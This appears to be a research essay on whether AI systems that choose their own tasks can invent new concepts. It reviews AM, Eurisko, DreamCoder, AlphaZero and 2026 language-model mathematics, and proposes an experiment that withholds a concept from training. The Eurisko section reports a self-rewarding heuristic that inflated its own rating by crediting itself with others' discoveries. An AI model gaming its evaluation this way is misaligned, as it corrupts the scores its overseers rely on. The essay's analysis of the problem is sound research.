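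## Has any system that sets its own tasks produced a new concept?

The strongest candidate is Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that chose its own tasks and used no language model. It designed a circuit component that its creator then used as a building block for chips. No agent whose goals come from a language model has produced an equally clear example. In 2026, language models produced proofs containing mathematical tools that appear to be new, and one of these tools has already led to a further theorem, but people had chosen the problems.

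### AM's numbers and primes

Eurisko grew out of AM, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in 1976 to do simple mathematical research. Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* describes how AM started with about 100 concepts from elementary set theory, such as union, and 250 heuristics (rules of thumb) for defining and studying new ones. AM kept a list of possible tasks, each with reasons for doing it, and worked on the one with the highest priority. One task was to try to generalise prime numbers, because they had proved so useful. In an hour AM rediscovered hundreds of known concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic.

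Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) reconstructs how Lenat's program AM arrived at numbers. AM loosened its test for whether two lists were equal and got a test for whether they were the same size. It then used another heuristic to find a standard form that would make any two lists of the same size equal. This form replaced every item with the symbol T, so any list of three things became (T, T, T). Lenat named these lists "Numbers", and AM got arithmetic by applying its list operations to them. For example, joining (T, T) to (T, T, T) gives (T, T, T, T, T), which is 2 + 3 = 5.

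AM reached prime numbers with a heuristic for partial overlaps. If some examples of one concept are also examples of another, the heuristic defines the overlap as a new concept. AM used it to make a concept of the numbers with exactly two factors, such as 7, which has only 1 and 7. It then restricted addition to primes, examined the sums, and proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Haase argues that AM could never have done this if it had only recorded the overlap as a statistic.

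Primes come close to meeting the weak standard when compared with AM's 100 starting concepts, since they were reusable and made a new conjecture possible. They were not new to human knowledge, because people had known about them for more than two thousand years. Primes fail the strong standard by either comparison, because AM defined them using concepts it already had.

Lenat himself came to doubt that AM's discovery of arithmetic meant much. In *EURISKO* (1983), he points out that AM started with the concept of a bag, a collection in which items can repeat, and that bags are already the natural way to represent the numbers in a sum.

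He also attributed much of AM's success to its programming language. AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program and made new concepts by altering the code. Lisp is so closely related to mathematics that these alterations often produced another meaningful mathematical concept. For example, if we take a program that compares two lists item by item and delete the step that compares the items, it becomes a test of whether the lists have the same length. When Lenat made similar changes to heuristics, which don't correspond so neatly to Lisp, the results were almost always useless. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, write that such findings raise the question of "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts an AI discovers.

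Some of the meaning came from Lenat, who, as Haase points out, connected the lists of Ts with numbers by naming them. The heuristic that produced those lists ran only once. It could recognise only a few kinds of similarity between lists, and the lists of Ts had no structure left for it to work on.

Human language may play the same role for a language model that Lisp played for AM. A small change to a sensible goal usually gives another sensible goal (for example, "slice the potato" becomes "slice the cheese"), so a model can easily produce many goals without going beyond the concepts that the language already expresses well.

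### Eurisko's fleet and its circuit

Lenat designed Eurisko to discover heuristics as well as concepts. It stored each heuristic as dozens of small labelled parts instead of one block of code, so that a change to one part would usually make sense. Its results in mathematics were modest. After about 500 hours, it had considered another thousand concepts and found 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics, but it had found no powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

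Eurisko did better at Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships under detailed rules. Most entrants in a 1981 tournament brought about 20 large ships with enormous guns. Eurisko simulated battles for much of its 1,300 hours of computing time to design its winning fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Some of the design came from accidents. In one simulated battle, the losing side's lifeboat was too small and agile to hit, so Eurisko included a similar ship in later fleets.

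Eurisko also drew a general rule from these battles: the right design is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. The rule was still useful in 1982, after the organisers had changed the game to remove the weaknesses Eurisko had exploited. It is reusable but hardly new, and Lenat describes most of Eurisko's other findings as loopholes in the game's rules. He also reviewed its work after every 12 hours or so of running and deleted the heuristics he thought were bad. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the victory and Eurisko 40%.

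The circuit component is a more convincing example of a new concept. Lenat and an electronics expert, James Gibbons, used Eurisko to look for devices for three-dimensional chips. Heuristics that favoured symmetry soon led it to a device that computes the logical operations NAND and OR at the same time, with only seven small regions of material. Lenat's project then adopted the device as the basic unit of its chip designs.

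The device arguably meets the weak standard. Lenat presents it as new, and engineers could reuse it to describe larger circuits more briefly. It is less clear whether it also made previously unreachable designs reachable. It fails the strong standard because describing its seven regions is enough to define it. People also supplied much of the setup: Lenat provided the initial heuristics, and Gibbons decided that Eurisko should work with conduction paths instead of individual charge carriers. The evidence is Lenat's own account, which mentions no use of the device outside his project.

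Lenat thought that a program experimenting in a simulator could never get beyond the knowledge built into the simulator. With a simulator of Newtonian physics, it might rediscover Newton's laws but not Einstein's. A simulator can still reveal unforeseen consequences of its rules, as the Traveller fleet did for the designers who wrote that game's rules. OMNI-EPIC's physics simulator could likewise reveal an unexpected way for a robot to move, but not an unknown law of motion.

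Eurisko also ran into trouble when its heuristics could affect their own ratings. One new heuristic quickly gained almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared. Lenat eventually had to protect a small part of the code from changes. Cao and Yang think a truly open-ended system must be able to revise its standards for judging concepts, and any such system would face this problem.

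### Programs that extend their own language

DreamCoder creates new concepts more systematically. As Cao and Yang describe it, the system solves a set of programming tasks, finds fragments that recur in its solutions, and saves them as functions for later programs. For example, if many of its programs go through a list and keep only the items that pass some test, it can save that fragment as a function called "filter". Those programs then become shorter, and a harder task may come within its search budget. These are the two conditions in Cao and Yang's definition of a good primitive.

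DreamCoder shows that a program can usefully enlarge its own vocabulary. But people chose its tasks and its measure of success, and its best-known products are rediscoveries, such as standard functional-programming tools. It therefore meets the weak standard relative to its starting language, but not relative to human concepts.

Cao and Yang rank systems on four levels of "innovation autonomy" and put DreamCoder on the second highest. A system on the highest level would invent concepts, reuse them in different fields and revise its own standards for judging them. They find no current system that clearly does this.

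DreamCoder's method could help a goal generator. Voyager, LMA3 and OMNI-EPIC store completed tasks or skills, but they don't search those records for shared patterns worth naming.

### Exercises and experiments that a model sets itself

Absolute Zero, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a language model on programming exercises that the model writes itself. The model proposes a short Python program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The model then practises three kinds of exercise: predicting the output, finding an input that would produce it, and working out the program from examples.

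The reward for proposing an exercise depends on s, the model's average success rate at solving it. The reward is 1 − s, except that exercises the model always or never solves earn nothing. An exercise it solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one it solves six times in eight earns 0.25. This favours exercises at the edge of the model's ability, but an exercise can be that hard just because it needs a long calculation, with no new concept. The "zero" in the name refers only to the exercises, since the model had already learned from human text and code. People also decided which three kinds of exercise it could propose.

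In R-Zero, another 2025 system, one copy of a model writes questions that are difficult for another copy. R-Zero has the same limitation. Both systems change the model's weights, so a new concept could in principle form in them, but better test scores would not show that one had.

WorldLLM and AutoDiscovery choose what to investigate. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* explains that WorldLLM receives no external reward and picks actions for what they might reveal about its hypotheses. It did best when it looked for situations that its hypotheses predicted badly. But people specified the environment those hypotheses describe and determined what kinds of hypothesis WorldLLM could consider.

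AutoDiscovery has more freedom because nobody gives it a research question. It estimates a language model's belief in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and searches for hypotheses that produce a large change, known as Bayesian surprise. In a simple version, if p is the probability the model gives the hypothesis beforehand and q the probability afterwards, the surprise is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

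A change from 50% to 90% scores about 0.37, while a change from 90% to 95% scores about 0.02. The search therefore favours results that greatly change the model's estimate.

A surprising result can involve only old concepts. If a dataset has columns for income and sleep, an unexpected relationship between them is a discovery, but somebody had already decided that both were worth recording. AutoDiscovery works within datasets that people supply. It would come closer to the weak standard if it defined a new quantity that explained many results and then used it in later hypotheses.

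### Asking for unusual ideas

Another approach is to tell the model to break the rules. Universe of Thoughts, the method that rewrote the rules of a one-lane bridge, does this in what Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani call its transformational mode.

The transformational mode was less successful on 100 tasks that called for scientific hypotheses. With Qwen3-14B, the exploratory mode, which keeps the rules fixed, did best of the seven methods. Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani found that the transformational mode could identify a worthwhile rule change and then fail to carry its consequences through to the final hypothesis. Results improved when they had the model reason explicitly about those consequences. It may therefore be easier for a model to drop an assumption than to work out everything that depended on it.

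People chose the problem and the requirements the model had to satisfy, and told it to change the rules. The method meets neither standard because each new rule serves a single problem and doesn't become a concept for later ones.

The Cultural Alien Sampler looks for ideas that are untypical of human culture. Artiles, Yakura and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Alien Sampler*, trained two small language models on lists of concepts associated with paintings. One learned which concepts go together in a single painting, and the other learned which occur in the work of the same artist. The sampler generates 256 candidate combinations with the first model, ranks them with both, and scores each as

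(1 − β)(256 − R₁) − β(256 − R₂)

R₁ is the combination's rank for coherence and R₂ is its rank for typicality, where 1 is the most coherent or most typical. Artiles and colleagues set β to 0.85, so a change in typicality rank counts more than five times as much as an equal change in coherence rank. The combinations remain fairly coherent mainly because the first model generated all the candidates.

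An image generator turned the chosen concepts into pictures, and people compared these with pictures based on concepts chosen by GPT-4o, by art students or at random. The sampler's pictures were rated significantly more harmonious than GPT-4o's. They also scored higher for originality, but that difference was not statistically significant. The sampler repeated concepts less often than GPT-4o did. Of the concepts GPT-4o chose, 59% had also appeared in its other runs, and this rose to 74% when it could choose any concepts instead of using a list.

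So a system can learn to avoid the obvious, which should help make language models' proposals less narrow. But the sampler can only select from a list of 3,500 existing concepts. That allows about 7.1 billion sets of three, all of them recombinations. People also supplied the starting concepts, and the sampler can't add to the list, so it can't meet either standard.

### Concepts without words

Some systems develop skills without any human descriptions. In a method called Diversity Is All You Need (2018), a simulated robot receives a randomly chosen number, z, and a second network tries to guess the number from the situations, s, that the robot reaches. The robot's reward is

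ln q(z | s) − ln p(z)

Here p(z) is the chance of drawing that number, and q(z | s) is the probability the second network gives it. With eight equally likely numbers, the reward is zero if the network gives the right number a chance-level probability of 1/8, and about 2 if it gives that number a probability of 90%. To get more reward, the robot has to behave differently for each number. Simulated robots trained this way learned to run, jump and flip, though nobody had given them these goals.

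A skill that has no name isn't necessarily a new concept, since anyone watching a robot flip over can describe what it is doing. The method also rewards any distinguishable behaviour, so it may produce many skills with no other use.

The chess program AlphaZero provides better evidence. It learned from the rules and games against itself, without any human games. Schut and colleagues searched its internal activity for patterns that corresponded to ways of playing. They kept those that another network could learn from examples and that didn't seem to be present in human games. They then showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated these patterns, along with AlphaZero's moves. All four did better afterwards on new positions of the same kind. With only four players, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from practice.

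These patterns may well meet the weak standard, because they appear to be new to chess and the best players in the world could reuse them. The grandmasters learned them from examples, much as Carey thinks people can learn the concept of a kangaroo. It is still unclear whether the patterns meet the strong standard, since each one has an exact definition in terms of AlphaZero's calculations, even if nobody can put it into a useful sentence.

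AlphaZero's goal was always to win at chess, and it didn't choose that goal. It also wasn't trained on human text, so its success isn't evidence against the view that models trained on text can only recombine existing ideas. But it does show that new concepts can exist inside a network before anyone has words for them.

### Who posed the mathematical problems of 2026?

Mathematics is a natural place to look for new concepts from language models, because in 2026 they solved some of its most famous problems. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), the model used techniques from algebraic number theory that mathematicians had developed for entirely different purposes.

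Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that these techniques were not new, although their use on this problem appeared to be. That makes the proof an example of combinatorial novelty, and its value shows that recombining known techniques can produce an important result. But the model did not choose the problem. A contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) says the model needed no human help "once it had been trained and then given the problem".

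Other results followed the same pattern. By August OpenAI had announced solutions to ten major problems, and Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, stressed that models could find difficult proofs as well as counterexamples. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann had posed in 1859, with the help of Claude. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, notes that the formal proof is 17 million lines long.

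The largest collection is OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026, which contained 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a single agent produced almost every result from a single prompt. The problems were again open questions that people had already asked.

A proof can introduce new concepts even if the problem is old, so Xie searched the manuscripts for new mathematical tools in *What the Machine Invented* (2026). For each of 38 groups of problems, an AI system identified the main tools in the proof, looked for earlier versions of them, and graded their novelty. Xie counts a tool as new if this search found no precedent, even if all its parts are familiar. This criterion is close to the weak standard.

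Several devices received this grade. One comes from the proof that no general procedure can decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Others were only new combinations, or old methods in new settings. Xie found no new foundational theory on the scale of the most important ones mathematicians have created. These grades are provisional because the literature searches were incomplete, and the selection favoured famous problems.

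Xie has already reused one of the tools, called the signed restriction lemma. It concerns circuits made of AND and OR gates, whose depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. OpenAI's manuscript had used the lemma to show that circuits of depth three need a very large number of gates to solve a certain problem. Xie combined it with established techniques and extended the result to every fixed depth D of three or more. For large inputs of n bits, the number of gates must be at least

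2^(c (n log n / log log n)^(1/(D − 1)))

where c is a positive number that depends on D.

This is the best evidence that a language model has produced a concept that meets the weak standard. A lemma is a statement rather than a concept in the everyday sense, but mathematicians can use it as a single unit, and this one helped establish a result beyond the original proof. If the lemma is new, the main doubt is whether Xie could have reached that result without it. One reuse, by someone looking for tools to reuse, is also much less than adoption by a whole field. The lemma fails the strong standard, as does anything else that mathematicians define in existing terms.

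The lemma isn't direct evidence that a language-model goal generator can produce a new concept, because it was a means to a goal that people had set. Direct evidence would require a model to pose the problem itself. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (Acuaviva and Acuaviva, 2026) describes a system that goes part of the way. It searches the literature for open problems and tries to solve them, so it selects its own tasks, but mathematicians have already stated all of them.

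In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a published paper and asked it for a conjecture that nobody had stated before. In one version, the agent followed citations to earlier and later papers and drew a graph of their theorems. The links in the graph showed how one theorem built on another, for example by weakening an assumption or moving to a new setting. The agent then looked for a next step in the pattern and checked whether anyone had already proposed it.

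One of the papers showed what happens when finitely many positions are relabelled in Wythoff Nim, a game in which players remove counters from two piles. An agent without the graph proposed a conjecture about relabelling a rectangle of positions in the same game. The agent with the graph proposed that the effect occurs in a family of related games, a result that would unite the paper's theorem with an older one.

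Kambhamettu and colleagues did this for 30 papers and had three language models compare the resulting conjectures. The models chose the conjecture from the graph in 50 of 90 comparisons and the other in 29, with 11 ties. They rated the graph's conjectures more significant and ambitious but less plausible. The overall preference is uncertain, because judgements about the same pair aren't independent, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when each paper counted only once. A mathematician who had written 12 of the papers preferred the graph's conjecture for 8 of them, but random choice would give 8 or more about one time in five.

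These are real examples of a model posing problems, although people chose the starting papers and told it to produce a conjecture. The Wythoff conjecture is exploratory novelty and doesn't meet the weak standard, because it extends a known result to a known family of games without introducing a new concept. The method encourages this kind of novelty, since the agent is told to continue the ways theorems have developed so far.

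Some mathematicians doubt that models can judge which problems deserve attention. Cai Yunfeng, a researcher in applied mathematics and AI, told Beijing Daily, in *人工智能批量解题?* (2026), that AI can attempt conjectures but may not recognise which questions are worth studying or which methods could lead to new theories. *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) lists choosing the problem and creating concepts among the indispensable human contributions to a paper. The experiment by Kambhamettu and colleagues suggests that models have begun to choose problems. Their November 2026 paper reports no further work on the conjectures, and mathematicians usually need years to find out whether a question was a good one.

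## What experiment could tell a recombination from a new concept?

The most informative experiment would remove a concept from a model's training text, place the model in a world where that concept is useful, and check whether the model reinvents it. Researchers have already tried parts of this design. The novelty measures in most papers on goal generators can't distinguish a recombination from a new concept, because they compare a goal with the way people write rather than with the concepts people have.

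### Why the usual measures fall short

Suppose a kitchen agent has never encountered the concept of leverage. It has a beam that hangs from its middle, with hooks along both sides. After some practice, it learns to multiply each object's weight by its distance from the middle and add up the results on each side. The beam tips towards the side with the larger total. Physicists call weight times distance the moment, or turning effect. The agent calls it "pull" and sets itself the goal "make the pull equal on both sides".

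An embedding would probably place this sentence very close to "make both sides weigh the same", so a filter might reject it as a duplicate. But the goals are different, because 5 kilograms on the sixth hook will balance 6 kilograms on the fifth. If the agent had invented a word and written "equalise the glorp", the filter might have rejected the goal as nonsense. "Liberate an egg from its shell above a concave vessel" only means cracking an egg into a bowl, but its odd wording could make it look newer than either of the other goals.

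The diversity scores for LMA3 and OMNI-EPIC partly depend on embeddings, so they share this weakness. A language model's judgment that a task is "interesting" shares it too, because the model learned from human text which things are alike. Searching online, as OMNI-EPIC suggests, doesn't solve the problem, because a search for the full description of "Dodgeball Arena" might well find no match even though dodgeball is a familiar game.

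### Searching everything a model has read

The developers of the language model OLMo-2 published its training data, which allows a more thorough search. Ono Filho (2026), in *Interrupting the Loop*, counted how many four-word sequences in the model's output appeared nowhere in that data.

Ono Filho also pushed the model towards less obvious words. Whenever it was undecided about the next word, t, the program scored each plausible candidate by

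ln P(t) + λz(t)

Here P(t) is the model's own probability for the word, and z(t) is the word's embedding distance from the recent text, measured in standard deviations above the average candidate's. The number λ sets how strongly the formula favors distant words. With λ = 2, a word one standard deviation above average becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely relative to an average one.

The share of four-word sequences that were new rose from 21.5% without the push to 36.0% with λ = 1 and 45.5% with λ = 2. But Ono Filho found no sign that the ideas improved. In one test, other models wrote programs for packing items into as few bins as possible. With or without the push, the models rediscovered a standard method and failed to beat it. In another test, language models rated the surprise of free-writing passages from 0 to 10. The average was 2.97 with the push and 3.48 without it, a difference that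 could easily be due to chance. Both tests were small, and Ono Filho acknowledges that the rating test could have missed an effect of half a point.

A larger study that Ono Filho cites had a similar result. Saakyan and colleagues collected 8,618 expert annotations of expressions and ranked the expressions by how new their word sequences were. The experts considered only about 9% of the expressions in the top quarter creative.

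Language-model judges can also rate repeated text as novel. In longer runs, Ono Filho interrupted the model every 150 to 300 tokens (words or parts of words) with one of four fixed sentences, and the model often responded by copying long stretches of its own earlier text. The judge was given only the 600 tokens before each passage, so it rated many of the copies as surprising. An interestingness filter that is given only part of an archive could make the same mistake.

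A corpus search can show that a phrase is old, but failing to find the phrase doesn't show that the idea is new, because the idea may appear in the corpus in other words. To check whether "pull" was new, someone would have to read the passages about see-saws, crowbars and long-handled spanners and decide whether any contained the concept.

### Models that have never read about a concept

An easier experiment starts with a concept that people already have and keeps it out of the model's training text. If the model then produces the concept, we will recognise it and know that the model didn't copy it. The concept will be new only to the model, but that is enough to test the claim that a model can only recombine the concepts it has read about.

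One method is to train a model only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. It proposes testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines, or Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind photocopiers. It also repeats a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

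The choice of invention matters. People were writing about helicopters in the nineteenth century, so a model could describe one without forming a new concept. Turing's machine would be a better test. General relativity is harder to assess because Einstein had published some of its central ideas by 1911.

Levine and colleagues tried a simpler test in which models trained on pre-1931 text had to write Python programs after seeing a few examples. All the correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, the model was given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places through the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. They think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That is impressive for a model that has never read about computers, but mathematicians had the concept of an inverse long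 before 1931.

Later knowledge also leaks into collections of old text. Levine and colleagues found that talkie had learned some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM had learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, because library records sometimes date a whole series by its first volume. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version of another historical model was trained on some data from after 1900, so its developer trained a separate version without that data.

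To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM about 1,168 events after its cutoff. One version recalled about 0.6% of them on the looser of two measures, which didn't require the right year. The same version recalled only 20.3% of the events before its cutoff. If it recalled leaked events at the same rate, about 3% of the later events may have leaked into its training data.

Further training can also add modern ideas. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate talkie's answers, and an earlier version of talkie wrote in listicles after this training. Luo and colleagues were stricter, accepting only training responses whose words came from the old documents, apart from a short list of function words such as "the".

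A bigger problem is that these models are weak. Old text is scarce, and scanning errors make it less useful. Levine and colleagues found that training on text from conventional scanning software was only 30% as effective as training on text that people had transcribed. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when the researchers measured the probabilities they assigned to possible answers, but they couldn't compete with commercial models at writing answers. So if such a model fails to invent xerography, the reason may just be that the model is weak.

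Removing one concept from modern text would reduce this problem, because the model could still learn from nearly everything else. Cao and Yang imagine showing five apples, seven chairs and three people to a model that has never trained on mathematics and has no concept of number. They ask whether it would create the concept by itself and keep it for later use, and they believe no current system would.

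Number would be a poor choice for a real experiment, though. Almost every English sentence distinguishes singular from plural, and words such as "both", "twice" and "another" also convey something about number. Text without any of these would hardly be English. The experiment needs a concept that is useful in many situations but appears mostly in passages that researchers can find and remove.

In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues leave the training text unchanged and turn landmark discoveries into puzzles without the technical terms. This is much easier than changing the training text, but the model has probably read about the discovery and may recognise it in the puzzle, so a correct answer could come from memory.

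### Adding a dimension

Franceschelli and Musolesi discuss another test, called superspace extrapolation, which is close to Ord's idea of hyperpolation. A learner sees examples that vary along certain dimensions, then has to make predictions in a space with one more dimension. For example, an agent might learn how long potatoes of different sizes take to roast at 200°C, then have to predict how long they take at 160°C. The examples don't determine the answer, so the prediction shows what the agent assumes about a dimension it has never seen vary.

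Franceschelli and Musolesi doubt that such tests would scale, since someone has to invent each extra dimension. Scale matters less here, because one clear success would refute the claim that models can only recombine.

The main drawback for our purposes is that the question about 160°C already mentions the new dimension, temperature. Noticing without a hint that temperature matters would be more creative, so an experiment on goal generators should leave that step to the agent.

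### A beam and three jars

The turning effect would be a reasonable concept to withhold. Researchers could train three versions of a modern model:

- a full version, trained on all the text
- a filtered version, trained without any passage that states or uses the idea that a weight's effect depends on its distance from a pivot
- a control version, trained without an equal amount of unrelated text, to show how much the loss of text matters in itself

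Each version would generate goals for an agent in a simulated kitchen with a hanging beam, heavy doors, tins with tight lids and shelves that can tip over. The agent would choose its own goals, without being told to study the beam, and could save notes and programs.

The researchers would test the agent from time to time. Suppose a pan weighing 5 units hangs from the sixth hook on the left, and the agent has one attempt to level the beam by hanging jars that weigh 1, 2 and 3 units from the ten hooks on the right. If the jars can share a hook, there are 10³ = 1,000 ways to hang them, of which 33 work, so guessing succeeds about 3% of the time. An agent that has the concept can calculate an answer. The pan has a turning effect of 5 × 6 = 30, and hanging all three jars on the fifth hook gives (1 + 2 + 3) × 5 = 30.

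The agent might get a high score by learning a trick that works only on beams. The researchers would therefore also check whether it names the quantity or writes a program to calculate it, and whether it uses the concept elsewhere, for instance to prise the lid off a tin. Most importantly, they would look for new goals that depend on the concept, such as "build a balance that stays level while the jug fills with water".

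The experimenters could then replace the agent's note about the concept with an equally long note about something else and immediately repeat the tests. If the agent was relying on the concept, its scores should fall and it should stop proposing goals that depend on the concept. Cao and Yang recommend removing a concept and measuring the effect in this way, rather than relying on an observer's impression that something new has emerged.

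The researchers should also run the experiment in a kitchen with altered physics, where a weight's effect depends on the square of its distance from the pivot. Hanging all three jars on the fifth hook would then fail, because 6 × 5² = 150 while 5 × 6² = 180. A model that remembered the real rule would get this wrong at first, a bias that a model would not have if it had worked out its rule from the beam.

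The table shows what we should expect from the filtered version.

| Hypothesis | Ordinary kitchen | Altered kitchen | After losing the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can't form the concept | Scores stay low | Scores stay low | No change |
| It can form the concept | Scores rise with practice | Scores rise with practice | Scores fall |
| The concept leaked into its training | Scores are high from the start | Early answers follow the real rule | Little change |

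A success would meet the weak standard relative to the filtered text but not the strong one, because "weight multiplied by distance" defines the concept in familiar terms. Someone who holds the strong standard could therefore accept the result without changing their mind.

A failure to form the concept would be harder to interpret than a success. If the model forms the concept in only 1% of runs, researchers would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A few failed runs would not rule out that the model can form new concepts but rarely does.

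The kitchen experiment would at least rule out the explanation that an agent failed because there was no useful concept to find, since the researchers know that there is one. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) considers the possibility that AI has found no successor to general relativity because no simple, testable theory is left to find, and proposes testing AI in artificial worlds with hidden laws. Similarly, if an agent in Minecraft never proposes a goal that needs a new concept, the reason may be that no new concept would be useful in the game.

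### What could spoil the result

Leakage would be hard to prevent, because people often use the turning effect without naming it. For example, a repair manual might advise holding a spanner near the end of its handle. Before the experiment, researchers could ask the filtered model which way various beams would tip. If its answers already took distance into account, they would need to remove more text from the training data.

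The agent's observations could also give too much away. If they listed only the weight and distance of each jar, the agent would have few combinations to try, because the researchers would already have picked out the relevant properties. It would be better to report dozens of properties, including colour, temperature and size, and the prompt shouldn't suggest looking for a hidden quantity. A model can easily get credit for what people supplied. The judge in Ono Filho's first experiments, for example, sometimes rated the inserted sentences as the model's own writing.

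The simulator has to contain the physics of turning, but the agent and any other language model in the loop must not see its code. The model in CODE-SHARP, by contrast, had its game's source code. An ordinary model used to screen the goals might favour those that involved leverage and so guide the agent towards the concept. The screening should therefore also use the filtered version of the model.

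Finally, the researchers should explain the rule in one sentence to a separate copy of the filtered model. If that copy still can't use the rule, we can conclude very little from the other copies' failure to discover it.

### When a useful concept looks pointless

An interestingness filter could prevent the discovery even if the model were capable of it. To work out the turning effect, the agent would probably have to hang the same jar on one hook after another and see what balanced it. This is much like Zhang and colleagues' example of a pointless task, rearranging silverware into slightly different positions. A filter should reject most tasks of this kind, and it would have no obvious basis for accepting this one.

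This is an example of what Cao and Yang call the verifier gap. In its milder form, people know how to test an idea but have to wait for the result, as with a drug that needs years of trials. In the harder form, nobody can yet state the tasks that would test the idea, because stating them requires the concept. The value of entropy, for instance, became clear through later theories and technologies, and no measure available when the concept was introduced could have captured it.

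OMNI-EPIC discards the tasks its filter rejects, so it can't return to them when later discoveries make them useful. Faldor and colleagues compare the filter to researchers checking the literature before they publish an idea, but researchers can improve a rejected paper or send it to another journal.

Cao and Yang suggest keeping some apparently useless concepts for longer and removing those that never turn out to be useful. In the meantime, a system could use a provisional measure, such as how much a concept improves its predictions of new observations. The system may find ways to score well on this measure without producing anything useful, as Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic did, so they recommend correcting the measure whenever real results become available.

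The kitchen experiment could also show how much early judgement limits discovery. Some agents would discard rejected tasks at once, while others would keep them for 100 rounds before deciding. If only the agents that waited discovered the turning effect, the filter would partly explain why the goals are familiar.

### Could people recognise a goal outside their own concepts?

The researchers in this experiment would know which concept to look for. It would be harder to recognise a goal that depended on a concept nobody had.

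Language models may not be much help in making this distinction. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI had to choose which of two explanations was a conceptual reinterpretation. One pair was dark energy and grey dust, which were both proposed to explain why distant exploding stars look so faint. Given the real names, the model was right in 87% of 60 trials, but its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing, when the researchers replaced the names with meaningless ones.

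The exception was Einstein's theory of relativity, which the model identified every time, even without the names. It may have recognised the theory from other details, which is also a risk with the puzzles in *AInstein*. The test covered only five cases, two of them invented, and much better models were available in 2026. Still, a judge that recognises conceptual change mainly by remembering famous examples would be little use for identifying new cases.

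If the agent could define a new concept, people would have a good chance of recognising it, because they could learn it from the definition. Without a definition, they might still recognise it by studying examples, as the four grandmasters seem to have done with AlphaZero's patterns.

Researchers could also detect a concept without understanding it. Suppose an agent's notes often mention "glorp", and nobody can work out what it means. If deleting those notes makes the agent much worse at opening tins, moving furniture and levelling beams, the word must stand for something useful.

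However, this test depends on tasks that people understand. If a concept helped only with goals that we also couldn't understand, deleting it would make no difference we could measure, and we couldn't distinguish it from nonsense.
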